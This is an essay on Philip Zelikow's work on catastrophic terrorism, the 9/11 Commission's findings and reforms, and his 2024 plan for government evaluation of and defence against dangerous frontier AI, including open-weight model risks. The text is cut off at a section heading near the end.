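# Philip Zelikow's lessons from catastrophic terrorism and 9/11, applied to AI risk

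## Who Philip Zelikow is, and the 1998 warning about catastrophic terrorism

Philip Zelikow is an American historian and former diplomat. Much of his public work deals with how a government should prepare for a rare threat that could do enormous harm, mostly in three texts. In 1998 he wrote the essay "Catastrophic Terrorism" with Ashton Carter and John Deutch for the journal *Foreign Affairs*. In 2003 and 2004 he directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, and published *The 9/11 Commission Report*. In December 2024 he was lead author of *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a plan for defending against dangerous uses of frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time). The 2024 text mentions neither September 11 nor the 1998 essay, so the links from terrorism to AI have to come mostly from comparing the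 works.

Zelikow began as a lawyer, and his curriculum vitae lists several years of trial and appellate practice in Houston (Zelikow, 2024). In the Miller Center's *Interview 1 with Philip Zelikow* (2019), an oral history recorded in 2010, he recalls representing Vietnamese shrimpers whom the Ku Klux Klan was harassing on the Texas coast. His side revived a nineteenth-century state law on paramilitary organizations and won a court order against the Klan. As a graduate student, he studied how democracies fight internal wars while trying to keep their values, using the British suppression of the Arab revolt in Palestine as his case.

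He joined the Foreign Service in 1985 and worked on arms control in Vienna. From 1989 to 1991 he served on President George H. W. Bush's National Security Council staff, where his work included German unification. He then taught public policy at Harvard. In 1998 he moved to the University of Virginia to direct the Miller Center, which studies the presidency. After the 9/11 Commission he was counselor of the State Department until 2007, and since 2019 he has been a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford. As a historian he is best known for close studies of decisions made under pressure, above all those of the Cuban missile crisis.

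### The study group

Twelve people met in Washington on November 25, 1997, as the Universities Study Group on Grand Terrorism. The group included Ashton Carter, a Harvard professor and former assistant secretary of defense, and John Deutch, an MIT chemist and former director of central intelligence. *First Meeting on Nov. 25; Plans for Next Meetings* (Carter, Deutch and Zelikow, 1997) records the group's decision to recommend responses to the danger rather than analyze the threat further.

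Two months later, in *Plan for Meeting on January 28*, Zelikow (1998) defined grand terrorism for the members as politically motivated violence in which private groups or the secret agents of states used, or contemplated using, weapons of mass destruction against civilians or against unarmed or off-duty soldiers. He counted electronic attacks on vital computer codes along with the weapons in federal law. The definition depended on the kind of weapon and set no minimum number of deaths. He also asked the members to write each objective as a condition that would be true if policy had succeeded, concrete enough to measure. One draft objective was that the United States could establish the identity of every person entering the country. Another, which the essay left out, was a ban on all private military organizations without government authorization. The ban resembles the law he had used against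 the Klan, though he did not mention that case.

For the next meeting, Zelikow (1998), in *Plan for Meeting on February 16*, asked the members who, if anyone, was currently responsible for each task and who had the people and equipment to perform it. He attached a legal memo on the Posse Comitatus Act, which makes it a crime to use the Army or Air Force to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Congress had made exceptions that let soldiers search and arrest in a nuclear emergency. In a chemical or biological one, they could handle the weapon but could make arrests only for the immediate protection of life, and only if the police were unable to act.

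Stanford published the full report, *Catastrophic Terrorism: Elements of a National Policy* (Carter, Deutch and Zelikow, 1998), in October 1998. It describes a nine-month collaboration among faculty from Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Virginia, directed by Zelikow. The group included Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA; Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist; and Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general who later sat on the 9/11 Commission.

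### The danger between jurisdictions

The short version, *Catastrophic Terrorism* (Carter, Deutch and Zelikow, 1998), reached a wider public that autumn. It argued that small groups could now hope to obtain weapons that only states had possessed, while rich societies had come to depend on fragile networks for energy and information. It also argued that American superiority on the battlefield pushed enemies toward this kind of terrorism. But the essay mainly criticized how the US government was organized.

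They thought the worst danger would come from a plot that no agency was responsible for, which could happen even if every agency did its own job properly. National security agencies gather intelligence aggressively and try to act before an attack. Police and prosecutors mostly react to information that people bring them, arrest suspects after a crime, and work under rules of evidence that protect citizens' rights. A group like the bombers of the World Trade Center in 1993, with American and foreign members who moved in and out of the country over long periods, is both a foreign and a domestic matter, and both a crime and a security threat.

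Their example of what happens then was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had used sarin on civilians nearly a year earlier, and Japanese newspapers and broadcasters had reported it, yet the American government did not know. American officials had not learned what the Japanese police knew, and the Japanese agencies did not know what other local bodies in Japan had found out. The case is a good example of scattered knowledge but a weaker argument for reorganizing Washington, because the failure that cost lives was inside Japan and what the Americans missed was in the press. Better reading of foreign news would have caught it, and Carter and colleagues asked for more collection from newspapers and the internet and for full exchange of information with allies.

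They also saw a psychological obstacle. Some officials found the prospect so dreadful that they gave up on doing anything useful, as if they were contemplating a supernova. Others reacted with disbelief. To counter resignation, the authors cited the early nuclear age, when many thinkers expected doom and dismissed deterrence as hopeless. To counter disbelief, they cited the war planners of 1940 and 1941, whose estimates of the forces America would need drew wry smiles, and the U-2 spy plane, which seemed far-fetched in 1954 and was flying a few years later. Because these examples are all successes picked after the fact, they show that officials can wrongly dismiss a large program but don't help identify which ones should be dismissed.

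### The bodies they proposed

In May 1998 President Clinton had appointed a national coordinator for counterterrorism in the White House. The three authors thought this was harmless but not very useful, because power lies with the departments that have the people, equipment and money. Zelikow, who later saw the coordinator's office more closely, says in the Miller Center interview that the group run by Richard Clarke, who held the post, kept no record of its meetings, so anyone who wanted to know what it had decided had to ask Clarke. Carter later came to favor a central coordinating office, a "czar", once the government had built the capabilities for it to coordinate (Carter 2001, *National Innovation to Combat Catastrophic Terrorism*).

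The 1998 plan began with a National Terrorism Intelligence Center, which would collect and analyze information to warn of attacks. Because the center would see domestic police data, the plan placed it in the FBI rather than the CIA. The director of central intelligence would still chair its operating committee, alongside the FBI director and the deputy heads of the Defense, Justice and State departments and the National Security Council staff. The center's own director would come alternately from the FBI and the CIA. It would have no power to arrest or prosecute, and the courts, the congressional intelligence committees and the president's advisory board on foreign intelligence would oversee it. The arrangement was an elaborate compromise because the center would combine the intelligence agencies' freedom to look abroad with the FBI's authority to look at home, which American law had kept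 separate.

"Catastrophic Terrorism" proposed a National Information Assurance Institute to protect computer networks. It would sit outside government, with a board drawn from business and academia. Companies avoided working with the government because the cost was high, the risk was unclear and officials might be heavy-handed. They were also unwilling to reveal their weaknesses to competitors or pay for research they could not own. A neutral nonprofit could assess each company confidentially, test commercial products, study incidents and provide help on call. It would also set best practices, which market pressures such as insurance ratings would enforce without regulation.

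Another nonprofit, under contract to the FBI, would do strategic risk analysis. The method came from engineers, who search a dangerous system for the sequences of errors that end in catastrophe. Analysts would define the risks, gather data to compare how serious they were, and divide the problem into parts where money would do the most good. Carter and colleagues said government agencies could not do this well, and they modeled the nonprofit on the RAND Corporation, the research institute that advised the Air Force early in the nuclear era.

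The response to an attack would have two tiers. The FBI could continue to handle ordinary incidents with help from other agencies. If officials learned that a mass-casualty attack was imminent, the White House would set aside the usual arrangements and use every available means at once, from covert action to quarantines and the movement of thousands of soldiers. Doing that quickly would require plans and exercises, so the essay proposed two Catastrophic Terrorism Response Offices, with the secretary of defense responsible for both budgets. They would plan in normal times and take charge of coordination only when the president and the secretary activated them. One, in the secretary's own office, would prepare preemptive and retaliatory strikes with a small, secret staff from the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and the FBI. The other, in the U.S. Atlantic Command, would work on prevention, containment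 and the aftermath with the National Guard, the emergency management agency, health officials and local governments. The essay is inconsistent about who would be in command. In one passage the Defense Department takes "the leading role" in such a crisis, and a few paragraphs later it plays a strong supporting role, "but not the leading one."

The last proposal was a National Counterterrorism Acquisition Council under the Pentagon's chief buyer. Nearly two dozen agencies were sending Congress separate requests for everything from vaccines to research. Civilian agencies might fear a Pentagon takeover, but "Catastrophic Terrorism" argued that the military would be buying vast quantities anyway and that manufacturers would design for their largest customer. A seat on the council was therefore the civilian agencies' best chance of getting equipment that suited them.

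### Force, borders and a new crime

Meselson had suggested a treaty under which any country could prosecute a person who helped make biological weapons, as any country can prosecute a pirate. Existing treaties bound governments, but this one would let ordinary criminal courts try individuals wherever they were. Research on defenses against biological agents would stay legal. Carter and colleagues wanted to extend the idea to other weapons of mass destruction.

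The essay also proposed that states under suspicion should have to prove that they were not secretly developing such weapons. If they failed to, worried nations could take all necessary action in self-defense. In his January memo, Zelikow had tied that action to the United Nations Charter, a limit the essay omits. The essay also lowered the threshold for monitoring groups. The memo called for monitoring those that had "demonstrated" a motive and capacity to use these weapons, while the essay included any group that "might have" the motive and the means. The essay also called for the ability to use force anywhere in the world to stop an attack in preparation, as well as machine-readable passports, linked databases at border posts and, eventually, the identification of every person and all freight entering the country.

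### An objection from 1999

All this alarmed Flora Lewis, an American columnist in Paris. In *The New Anti-Terrorism*, published in The New York Review of Books on February 4, Lewis (1999) treated the essay and a recent speech by Defense Secretary William Cohen as the launch of a campaign for a new enemy to replace the Soviet Union. The article is partly mockery, but it also makes a serious argument that nobody could measure the odds of such an attack, and so nobody could compare that risk with the risk of neglecting education, health or pensions. The essay gave no cost estimates. Experience could not correct its proponents either, because they could credit the precautions if no attack came.

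Lewis also feared for liberty. She argued that the proposed intelligence center would see domestic information that the Constitution protected, and that the doctrine of prevention would license American attacks anywhere on the basis of a "sensed danger". She did not mention that the center would have no police powers, or that the authors had proposed oversight of it. She also left out their main argument about liberty, which was that an unprepared country would do worse things to its citizens in a panic. Carter later said that people should fear an ill-conceived response as much as the attack.

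Her criticism about the odds was sound, and the gap she identified resulted from the study group's decision at its first meeting not to examine the threat. The essay says the danger had not been as great since the Cuban missile crisis, but it neither estimates the probability of an attack nor offers a method for doing so. The nonprofit center for risk analysis was supposed to supply that later, after the government had committed itself to the essay's other proposals.

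### The forecast and September 2001

Zelikow had a chance to act on the warning before the attacks. He helped run the incoming Bush administration's transition team for the National Security Council at the end of 2000, and he told the Miller Center that the team put terrorism on its list of eight or ten top issues. The list, which was in no clear order, also included Iraq, North Korea, nuclear arms talks with Russia and the chance of another financial crisis. He calls the 1998 article "pretty alarmist, frankly", and says he had probably understood only a fraction of what the government then knew about the problem, because so much of it was secret.

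The attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people. In ORF America's *Two Decades After 9/11*, a 2021 interview, Zelikow recalls having written that a successful attack on the World Trade Center would be another Pearl Harbor, and he calls the warning timely. His recollection is close to the text but omits the condition Carter and colleagues set, that the 1993 bomb had been nuclear or had spread a deadly pathogen. The essay mentions airplane hijacking only as a legal precedent for prosecuting weapon makers. In his 2001 chapter, Carter gave the total destruction of both towers as an example of catastrophic terrorism, but on the same page he ranked such terrorism orders of magnitude above hijackings, which were the means used on September 11.

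The forecast of the aftermath was much better. "Catastrophic Terrorism" predicted that an attack would divide American history into a before and an after, followed by wider surveillance, detention of suspects, American counterattacks and a public verdict that leaders had been negligent. Within seven weeks of 9/11, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance. The government held suspects without trial at Guantánamo Bay and went to war in Afghanistan. The 9/11 Commission later found much the same gap between foreign and domestic intelligence that the essay had described, and the National Counterterrorism Center, created after the Commission's report, resembles the center proposed in 1998.

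Some of the proposals also turned out to be useful against a threat they were not designed for. The proposed border checks were meant mainly to make terrorists fear losing their weapon materials. The 9/11 hijackers carried no such materials, but they did have to cross borders. In UVA Today's *Philip Zelikow Looks Back at the 9/11 Commission Report He Guided*, Zelikow says that the plotters most feared being caught where officials examined travel documents, and that an immigration inspector in Florida turned one would-be hijacker away.

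None of this settles the argument with Lewis. The attacks showed that terrorists could kill on a scale she had thought too unlikely to plan around, but a single event is little evidence of how often such attacks will happen, and this one provides almost none about nuclear or biological weapons. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people. No terrorist group has since killed thousands with a weapon of the kind the essay was about. Zelikow credits layers of defense for the absence of another attack like September 11, telling UVA Today that the extremists still wanted to mount one but could no longer organize it. He may well be right, but Lewis had predicted this reply. Economists later tried to work around the unknown odds with break-even analysis, which calculates how many attacks a program would have to prevent to justify its cost.

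Both sides can cite the record on liberty. The harshest measures came after the attack, as the authors had predicted, but the country had not adopted most of their program beforehand, so nobody can know whether preparation would have prevented the panic. Lewis has the stronger case on preventive war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, arguing among other things that Saddam Hussein had failed to prove he had disarmed, and the inspectors who searched the country afterward found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

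## What the 9/11 Commission meant by a failure of imagination, and the reforms that followed

The 9/11 Commission's report, published in July 2004, is mostly a history of the plot and of what the government did about al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's organization. Its eleventh chapter, *Foresight-and Hindsight*, identifies failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The Commission found that quite a few people in Washington had thought of airliners being used as weapons, so "failure of imagination" did not mean that nobody had thought of it.

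### Four kinds of failure

The failure of imagination was largely a failure to grasp the scale of the threat. In a 1995 National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of assessment the intelligence agencies produce, analysts warned of attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. The 1997 update mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda, and the agencies completed no other estimate on terrorism before September 11. Senior officials therefore never had to settle whether al Qaeda was a nastier version of the terrorism they had known for decades or something new. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke was still asking Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, whether al Qaeda was "a big deal". When he urged her to picture the day after an attack, even he wrote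 of hundreds of dead Americans rather than thousands.

Some specialists rejected the larger picture outright. The Commission quoted a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center who wrote, a few months before the attacks, that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic," "grand" or "super" terrorism. Zelikow's 1998 study group had used both "catastrophic" and "grand" to describe its own subject. The chapter doesn't name the official, but he was Paul Pillar, who later became one of the Commission's most persistent critics. When he wrote, Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than fifty Americans, which supported his view.

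The bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in October 2000 shows the failure of policy. American officials had repeatedly warned the Taliban, who sheltered bin Laden in Afghanistan, that the United States would hold them responsible for his attacks. Evidence of al Qaeda's role came in during November, yet neither President Clinton nor President Bush took any action before September 11. The Commission thought bin Laden may well have concluded that attacks of that size carried no risk.

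The government was still relying on Cold War capabilities. NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, had considered hijacked planes in its exercises, but only planes arriving from abroad, which would leave time to identify them and launch fighters. All four September 11 flights took off inside the United States. The commissioners admitted that an expensive change of posture would have been hard to win support for before any such attack, but they criticized NORAD for not going through the available intelligence and trying to make the case.

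The Commission's main example of a management failure began in January 2000, when the CIA tracked Khalid al Mihdhar, a future hijacker, to Kuala Lumpur and then lost him and his companions in Bangkok. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, but nobody alerted the FBI or the immigration service, and on January 15 he and Nawaf al Hazmi landed in Los Angeles unnoticed. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, could have identified Hazmi from its own database, but it waited to be asked. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit recalled that he had not thought directing the case was his job. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs while no attending physician takes charge of the patient.

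Agencies also misunderstood orders from the top. In December 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote in a memo that "we are at war" and that he wanted no resources spared. The head of the National Security Agency believed that this applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought Tenet meant the other agencies.

### Imagination as a routine

The commissioners wanted government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". They said this took more than finding an expert who could imagine an aircraft being used as a weapon, and they had plenty of evidence that such experts existed. In 1995 an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef, who had organized the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, told the Philippine authorities that the two men had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists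 loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president. No mechanism existed for getting them, and the exercise ended without a clear answer.

Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a "suicide hijacking operation" in August 1999. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Someone planning a NORAD exercise suggested a scenario in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but the planners dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. A Justice Department lawyer, apparently on personal initiative, analyzed the legal issues in shooting down such a plane. None of this led to a change in airport security or air defense, because nobody had the job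 of testing the scenarios and acting on the results.

Intelligence officers already had a procedure for this. After Pearl Harbor they spent decades working out how to get warning of a surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind, and the Commission found four steps common to nearly all versions. Analysts think through how an enemy might launch a surprise attack. They identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities. Where feasible, the agencies collect intelligence on those signs. The government then adopts defenses that would block the attack or at least bring earlier warning. (Zelikow's 2024 plan for AI also begins by working out what an enemy could do, which he calls threat evaluation.)

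The Commission applied the method to aircraft attacks. The commissioners believed that if the Counterterrorist Center had studied such an attack from the terrorists' side, it would soon have noticed that their main constraint was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. The terrorists had never had such a person. Warning signs would therefore include possible terrorists training on large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. The center drew up no list of such signs, so the agencies had no instruction to look for them.

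In July 2001 an FBI report described potential terrorists' interest in flight training in Arizona. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behavior at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion. CIA director George Tenet was briefed on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the briefing had no effect on the government's warnings. Zelikow told UVA Today that the plot's leaders would probably have cancelled the operation had they known of the arrest, because Moussaoui's money and communications led back to the people supporting the hijackers.

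According to the Commission, the last step would have produced defenses such as stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights, and crews told to expect a different kind of hijacking. The Commission concluded that the method as a whole "did not fail", because the agencies had not really tried it on al Qaeda.

The one important exception was al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which analysts had regularly studied with these methods. Such weapons were the main concern of the 1998 essay, so the government had been doing some of what Carter, Deutch and Zelikow wanted, while it neglected the possibility of an attack with ordinary airliners. It is hard to judge from this exception how well the methods work, because al Qaeda never managed to attack the United States with such a weapon.

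### The center and the director

*How to Do It?*, the thirteenth chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, proposed a National Counterterrorism Center. The Commission distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines a problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from several agencies define it together from the start. The model for the center was the Pentagon's Joint Staff, which has one directorate for intelligence and another for planning operations. The center would likewise pool foreign and domestic intelligence on terrorism, draw up plans that assigned tasks to each agency, and track whether the agencies carried them out. It would not command the operations, and an agency head who objected to a plan could appeal to the National Security Council and the president. The Commission reworked the Mihdhar case to show how the center should handle a suspect on the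 way to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur.

*The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (Zelikow 2012) traces the center to the National Terrorism Intelligence Center of the 1998 essay. Zelikow developed the idea in 2002 as a member of the president's intelligence advisory board, which wanted to build the center on the CIA's existing one. The 2004 center would also plan operations, whereas the 1998 center was limited to intelligence. The president would appoint its head, who would have a say in choosing the counterterrorism chiefs of other agencies. Zelikow says the planning role came from what he learned on the Commission about the Kuala Lumpur case, and from watching the Joint Staff during the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Commission acknowledged that such a center might put too much power in one place.

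The Commission's other large proposal was to create a National Intelligence Director. The director of central intelligence ran the CIA, managed the fifteen intelligence agencies as a group, and served as the president's chief analyst. The Commission thought no recent director had been able to do all three jobs well, and that managing the agencies usually suffered. The director could not hire or fire the heads of most of the other agencies, and most of the intelligence budget went through the Defense Department. The new director would work in the Executive Office of the President with a few hundred staff, receive the national intelligence budget directly, and nominate the agencies' heads.

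Zelikow writes that he first preferred a strong White House committee to a new director. In 2002 the advisory board, for which he was a main drafter, warned President Bush that a new director without control of budgets and personnel would be "bureaucratically impotent", and that leaving the old post alone would be better than creating such a position. In his June 2004 outline for the Commission, he proposed only more authority for the existing director. The commissioners pressed for a new post, and he wrote the section that proposed it. That summer he told the Senate that a director outside the White House would need powers at least as strong, or the office would become a "fifth wheel".

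The compromise was close to what Zelikow had warned about. Bush refused to declassify the total intelligence budget, a step Zelikow considered the key to moving the money out of the Pentagon's control. After the Iraq intelligence failure, Democrats would not accept a director in the White House. An aide to Vice President Cheney inserted a clause protecting the authority of cabinet secretaries, and Congress left both the director's control of budgets and the center's planning role unclear. The law, which Bush signed on December 17, 2004, renamed the post Director of National Intelligence. According to Government Executive's *Intelligent Reform* (2005), the defense secretary could still draw up the budgets for probably 80 percent of intelligence spending.

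### The dispute over the finding

Pillar, who had also been deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center, criticized the phrase "failure of imagination" in *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer* (2021). He pointed out that terrorists had already tried to use hijacked airliners as weapons. He thought the hard part was working out which of many imagined methods a terrorist would use, and where. He considered the intelligence work a strategic success because the agencies had named bin Laden's group the top security threat by early 2001, but a tactical failure because they did not uncover the plot.

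The Commission itself had described the earlier schemes, so the existence of the idea does not refute its argument. Pillar's point about choosing among methods is much harder to answer. The commissioners tested their procedure on the one kind of attack they knew had happened, but an analyst in 1999 would also have had to apply it to truck bombs, boats, trains and poisons. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens of thousands of threat reports. Even Zelikow wrote in 2012 that hindsight had somewhat exaggerated the importance of the Arizona memo. The Commission's best reply is the last step of its method, adopting defenses, because a strong cockpit door stops a hijacker whether or not anyone has detected the plot. Pillar's claim of strategic success is also generous, since the Counterterrorist Center did not create a branch for strategic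 assessment until July 2001, and the branch's new chief started work on September 10.

Another objection is that people had imagined the danger but failed to act. The 1998 essay and the 1995 estimate, which listed targets, both support this reading. The Commission answered that Clinton, Bush and their advisers knew bin Laden was dangerous but did not grasp how many people he might kill, or how soon. It also said that a government finds it hardest to mount a major effort "while a problem still seems minor". On this account, imagination and policy are hard to separate, because leaders who expected a few dozen deaths chose measures suited to a threat of that size. Zelikow later remembered the critique as starting with policy, although the chapter puts imagination first.

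The government did act on the terrorist threat in the weeks before the year 2000. Jordan arrested sixteen al Qaeda terrorists, and a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. Both stories were on television, and information reached local police and airport managers who normally never saw it. In the summer of 2001 Tenet and Clarke raised the alarm again, but almost all of their warnings were secret, and FBI field offices saw nothing unusual. The leaders' willingness to act seems to have mattered less than whether the threat was concrete and widely known. But people were also anxious about computer failures in the winter of 2000, so the comparison with 2001 is imperfect.

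Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, focused more on the Commission's recommendations. *Dissecting the 9-11 Commission Report*, a blog post by TKM (2004), reprints long extracts from his review for The New York Times. Posner thought that an inquiry into the attacks should not also have made recommendations, and that seeking unanimity had damaged both the inquiry and the recommendations. He argued that the commissioners, split between the parties, could agree only by blaming the Clinton and Bush administrations equally, and that some of their proposals may have been second choices or the result of bargaining. He also complained that they had ignored bioterrorism and cyberterrorism. The omission is odd because Zelikow, the Commission's staff director, had put both at the center of his 1998 warning, though the Commission's task was to explain a particular attack.

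Posner followed the review with a book, *Preventing Surprise Attacks*. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) summarizes the book as arguing that the government had probably already reached the limit of what it could do to prevent such attacks, and that reforms would solve some problems while making others worse. Posner distrusted centralizing intelligence because it reduces competition and dissent. But he favored a domestic agency like Britain's MI5, and the columnist Hoagland, in *Intelligence reform is falling short*, thought he underestimated the danger to civil liberties.

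Richard Falkenrath, who had been Bush's deputy homeland security adviser, admired the report's history and thought its first nine chapters should become a basic text. But in his paper *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Falkenrath (2004) argued that the Commission had not shown how different policies could have prevented the attacks or said which officials were responsible, and that its recommendations did not follow from its account of events. In an introduction to *The Twilight War*, his 2011 afterword to the report, Zelikow defended the silence about blame by saying that a historian's job is to establish what happened and why, and that readers could be the jury.

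Falkenrath's charge about the recommendations is fair for the intelligence director but less so for the center. The center was a direct response to the Kuala Lumpur case, whereas James Schlesinger, a White House budget official, had suggested the director in 1971. Zelikow concedes this, quoting the historian Ernest May's remark that Washington "teems with solutions in search of problems". In *The Twilight War* Zelikow calls the neglect of proven warning methods the real problem, but neither proposal fixed it. The Commission's recommendation for the new center mentions warning in one short sentence and does not require anyone to carry out the four steps. Schmitt, in *Truth to Power?*, counted perhaps half a dozen pages on intelligence analysis in a report of nearly five hundred.

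### How the reforms have held up

Early assessments of the new director's post were poor. Pillar wrote in *Unintelligent Design*, published in The National Interest, that the post had gone through three able people in five years. The director oversaw agencies that mostly answered to cabinet secretaries, and the head of the counterterrorism center had two bosses, one for intelligence and one for planning. When a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit in December 2009, critics again said that officials had failed to connect the dots, and this time they blamed the bodies that were supposed to fix the problem. Pillar still advised against another reorganization, which would bring its own disruption. *The State of Intelligence Reform, 2009*, an appraisal in the CIA's journal, described the agencies as improved but "fundamentally unreformed".

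Zelikow was more satisfied in 2012. He thought the director had improved management, though less than he had hoped, and that the reforms had largely closed the gap between foreign and domestic intelligence. He credited the officials in charge more than the law for better major assessments, and he called the counterterrorism center an important innovation. He was judging his own work, but he acknowledged that others knew more than he did about how well the director managed the agencies. He has also disputed the saying that terrorists need to succeed only once, telling UVA Today that a single misstep can get them killed or captured. If he is right, layered defenses can achieve more than Posner expected, even when nobody knows the next plot.

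On May 20, 2026, Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, reviewed the record for the House Intelligence Committee. His *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* called the 2004 reforms necessary and consequential, but warned against treating the absence of another catastrophic attack as proof that the system works. Hoffman also questioned whether September 11 was mainly an intelligence failure. He noted that the president's daily brief of August 2001, which warned that bin Laden was determined to strike the United States, was the thirty-sixth such warning that year, and argued that good intelligence is useless if leaders will not act on it. This is fair, but repeated warnings that bin Laden meant to attack did not show which defenses to strengthen, and the Commission's method was meant to identify those defenses.

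Hoffman told the committee that budget cuts, the loss of experienced staff and a lower priority for counterterrorism were bringing back the neglect of the years before 2001. The FBI, for instance, had cut new agents' training from twenty-one weeks to sixteen. His most urgent concern was that the law bars the National Counterterrorism Center from acting against domestic threats. The Commission had designed the center to counter transnational groups that moved between foreign and American jurisdictions. Hoffman cited data showing that right-wing extremists now commit most terrorist killings in the United States, and he asked Congress to extend the center's analysis and coordination to domestic terrorism, with strong protections for civil liberties.

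## The 2024 plan for defense against dangerous AI, and what it takes from the earlier work

Twenty years after the Commission reported, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) set out an intelligence and defense program for the United States and its allies to counter dangerous AI. Zelikow wrote it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011; and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation.

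Zelikow and his co-authors thought "AI safety" had come to mean checking commercial products for hazards. They thought governments also had to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models, including models no Western company would ever build. The plan does not cover how armed forces should use AI themselves.

### Evaluation before defense

Governments would evaluate two kinds of threat. In the first, hostile states or malicious people use the best available models, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Zelikow and his colleagues worried especially about strategic surprise. An enemy might train a model on military files, criminal data or sensor readings, and governments would learn nothing about it from testing American commercial products. In the second, people lose control of a highly capable model, possibly one with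 artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed the best human abilities in nearly every field. Zelikow and his colleagues took no position on how soon AGI might arrive or how dangerous it would be.

Evaluators would first find out what an attacker or an out-of-control model could do. Their findings would guide countermeasures, which would probably also use advanced AI and might need classified intelligence or police data that companies don't have. Preparedness covers broader measures that help a society cope with new dangers.

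The natural candidates for this work were the British and American AI safety institutes (both since renamed), government bodies that test advanced models. They had agreed to cooperate and had begun pre-release tests of models from three leading companies. The authors admired them but thought nearly all such institutes were short of money. Because companies "should not grade their own homework," the institutes had to be able to judge the quality of a company's work, but they would not have to repeat every expensive test it ran. They would also weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, though elected governments would decide how much risk to accept.

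The plan relies at first on voluntary guidance, backed by the courts. If an institute found that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its usefulness, the maker would face lawsuits large enough to bankrupt it. A company that followed the guidance would have a "safe harbor", meaning some protection from liability. The threat of bankruptcy is a weak deterrent against the worst cases, because a company that would be bankrupted by a billion dollars of damage loses nothing more if the damage reaches a trillion. Anja Manuel directs the Aspen Strategy Group, where Zelikow and his co-authors had tried out some of their ideas in July 2024. Her paper in the group's *Intelligent Defense* (2024) called instead for limited mandatory testing.

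Zelikow and colleagues called the whole capacity to evaluate the worst dangers and prompt countermeasures a "base camp". Its evaluators would need the most advanced models that allies had made or enemies could make, and would have to keep up as those models improved. The summit in this metaphor was AGI, and Zelikow and colleagues left open whether governments should try to reach it or sponsor companies to do so. Schmidt soon took a firmer view. In March 2025, he and two other AI figures warned that running the AI race like the wartime atomic bomb program could backfire, as Nolan reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025).

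### Allies, companies and open models

A small group of allies would do the most sensitive work, an arrangement the paper called coalition defense. The group would grow out of the partnership between the British and American institutes. The paper advised against automatically admitting the rest of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and named no other members. National governments, not the evaluators, would remain responsible for regulating companies.

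A larger group would consist of countries that supply the hardware for advanced AI. Outside China, the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. One option was for the leading AI producers to share the benefits of safe systems with countries that accepted safeguards, and to enforce the bargain through export controls. China could join this group but not the inner one. The widest group would share scientific findings through an international panel that already included China and was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

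Private companies would do most of the technical work, because Zelikow and colleagues saw no prospect of governments matching the companies' money, staff or knowledge. Governments would therefore have an interest in keeping these companies profitable and attractive to investors. In return, the companies might accept duties to serve customers fairly, as railroads had, and limits on using government support to crush competitors. Zelikow and colleagues advised against relying heavily on nationalization or "blunt coercion". They also noted that the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, would let the president commandeer chips from Nvidia. Such a power gives a government leverage over companies that an ordinary customer lacks. The evaluators' independence could also suffer, since they would be judging companies that their own governments depended on.

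The 2024 plan calls for a presumption against releasing frontier models as open-weight models until independent evaluators have examined them. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them once they are published. Users can strip out the model's safeguards or train it further on virology papers so that it becomes a better tutor for making biological weapons, and no company can watch what they do. Later techniques can also make a model more capable than it seemed when its developers tested it. Evaluators should therefore remove the safeguards themselves and train the model on the kind of data an enemy would use.

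All this makes sense for an American company deciding whether to publish a model, but an American presumption would not bind a Chinese developer, and the plan opens by suggesting that the world's best open-weight model might already be Chinese. Zelikow and colleagues conceded that restrictions could slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not prevent it, and that governments would need evaluation and countermeasures even more if restrictions failed.

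### Deciding without a forecast

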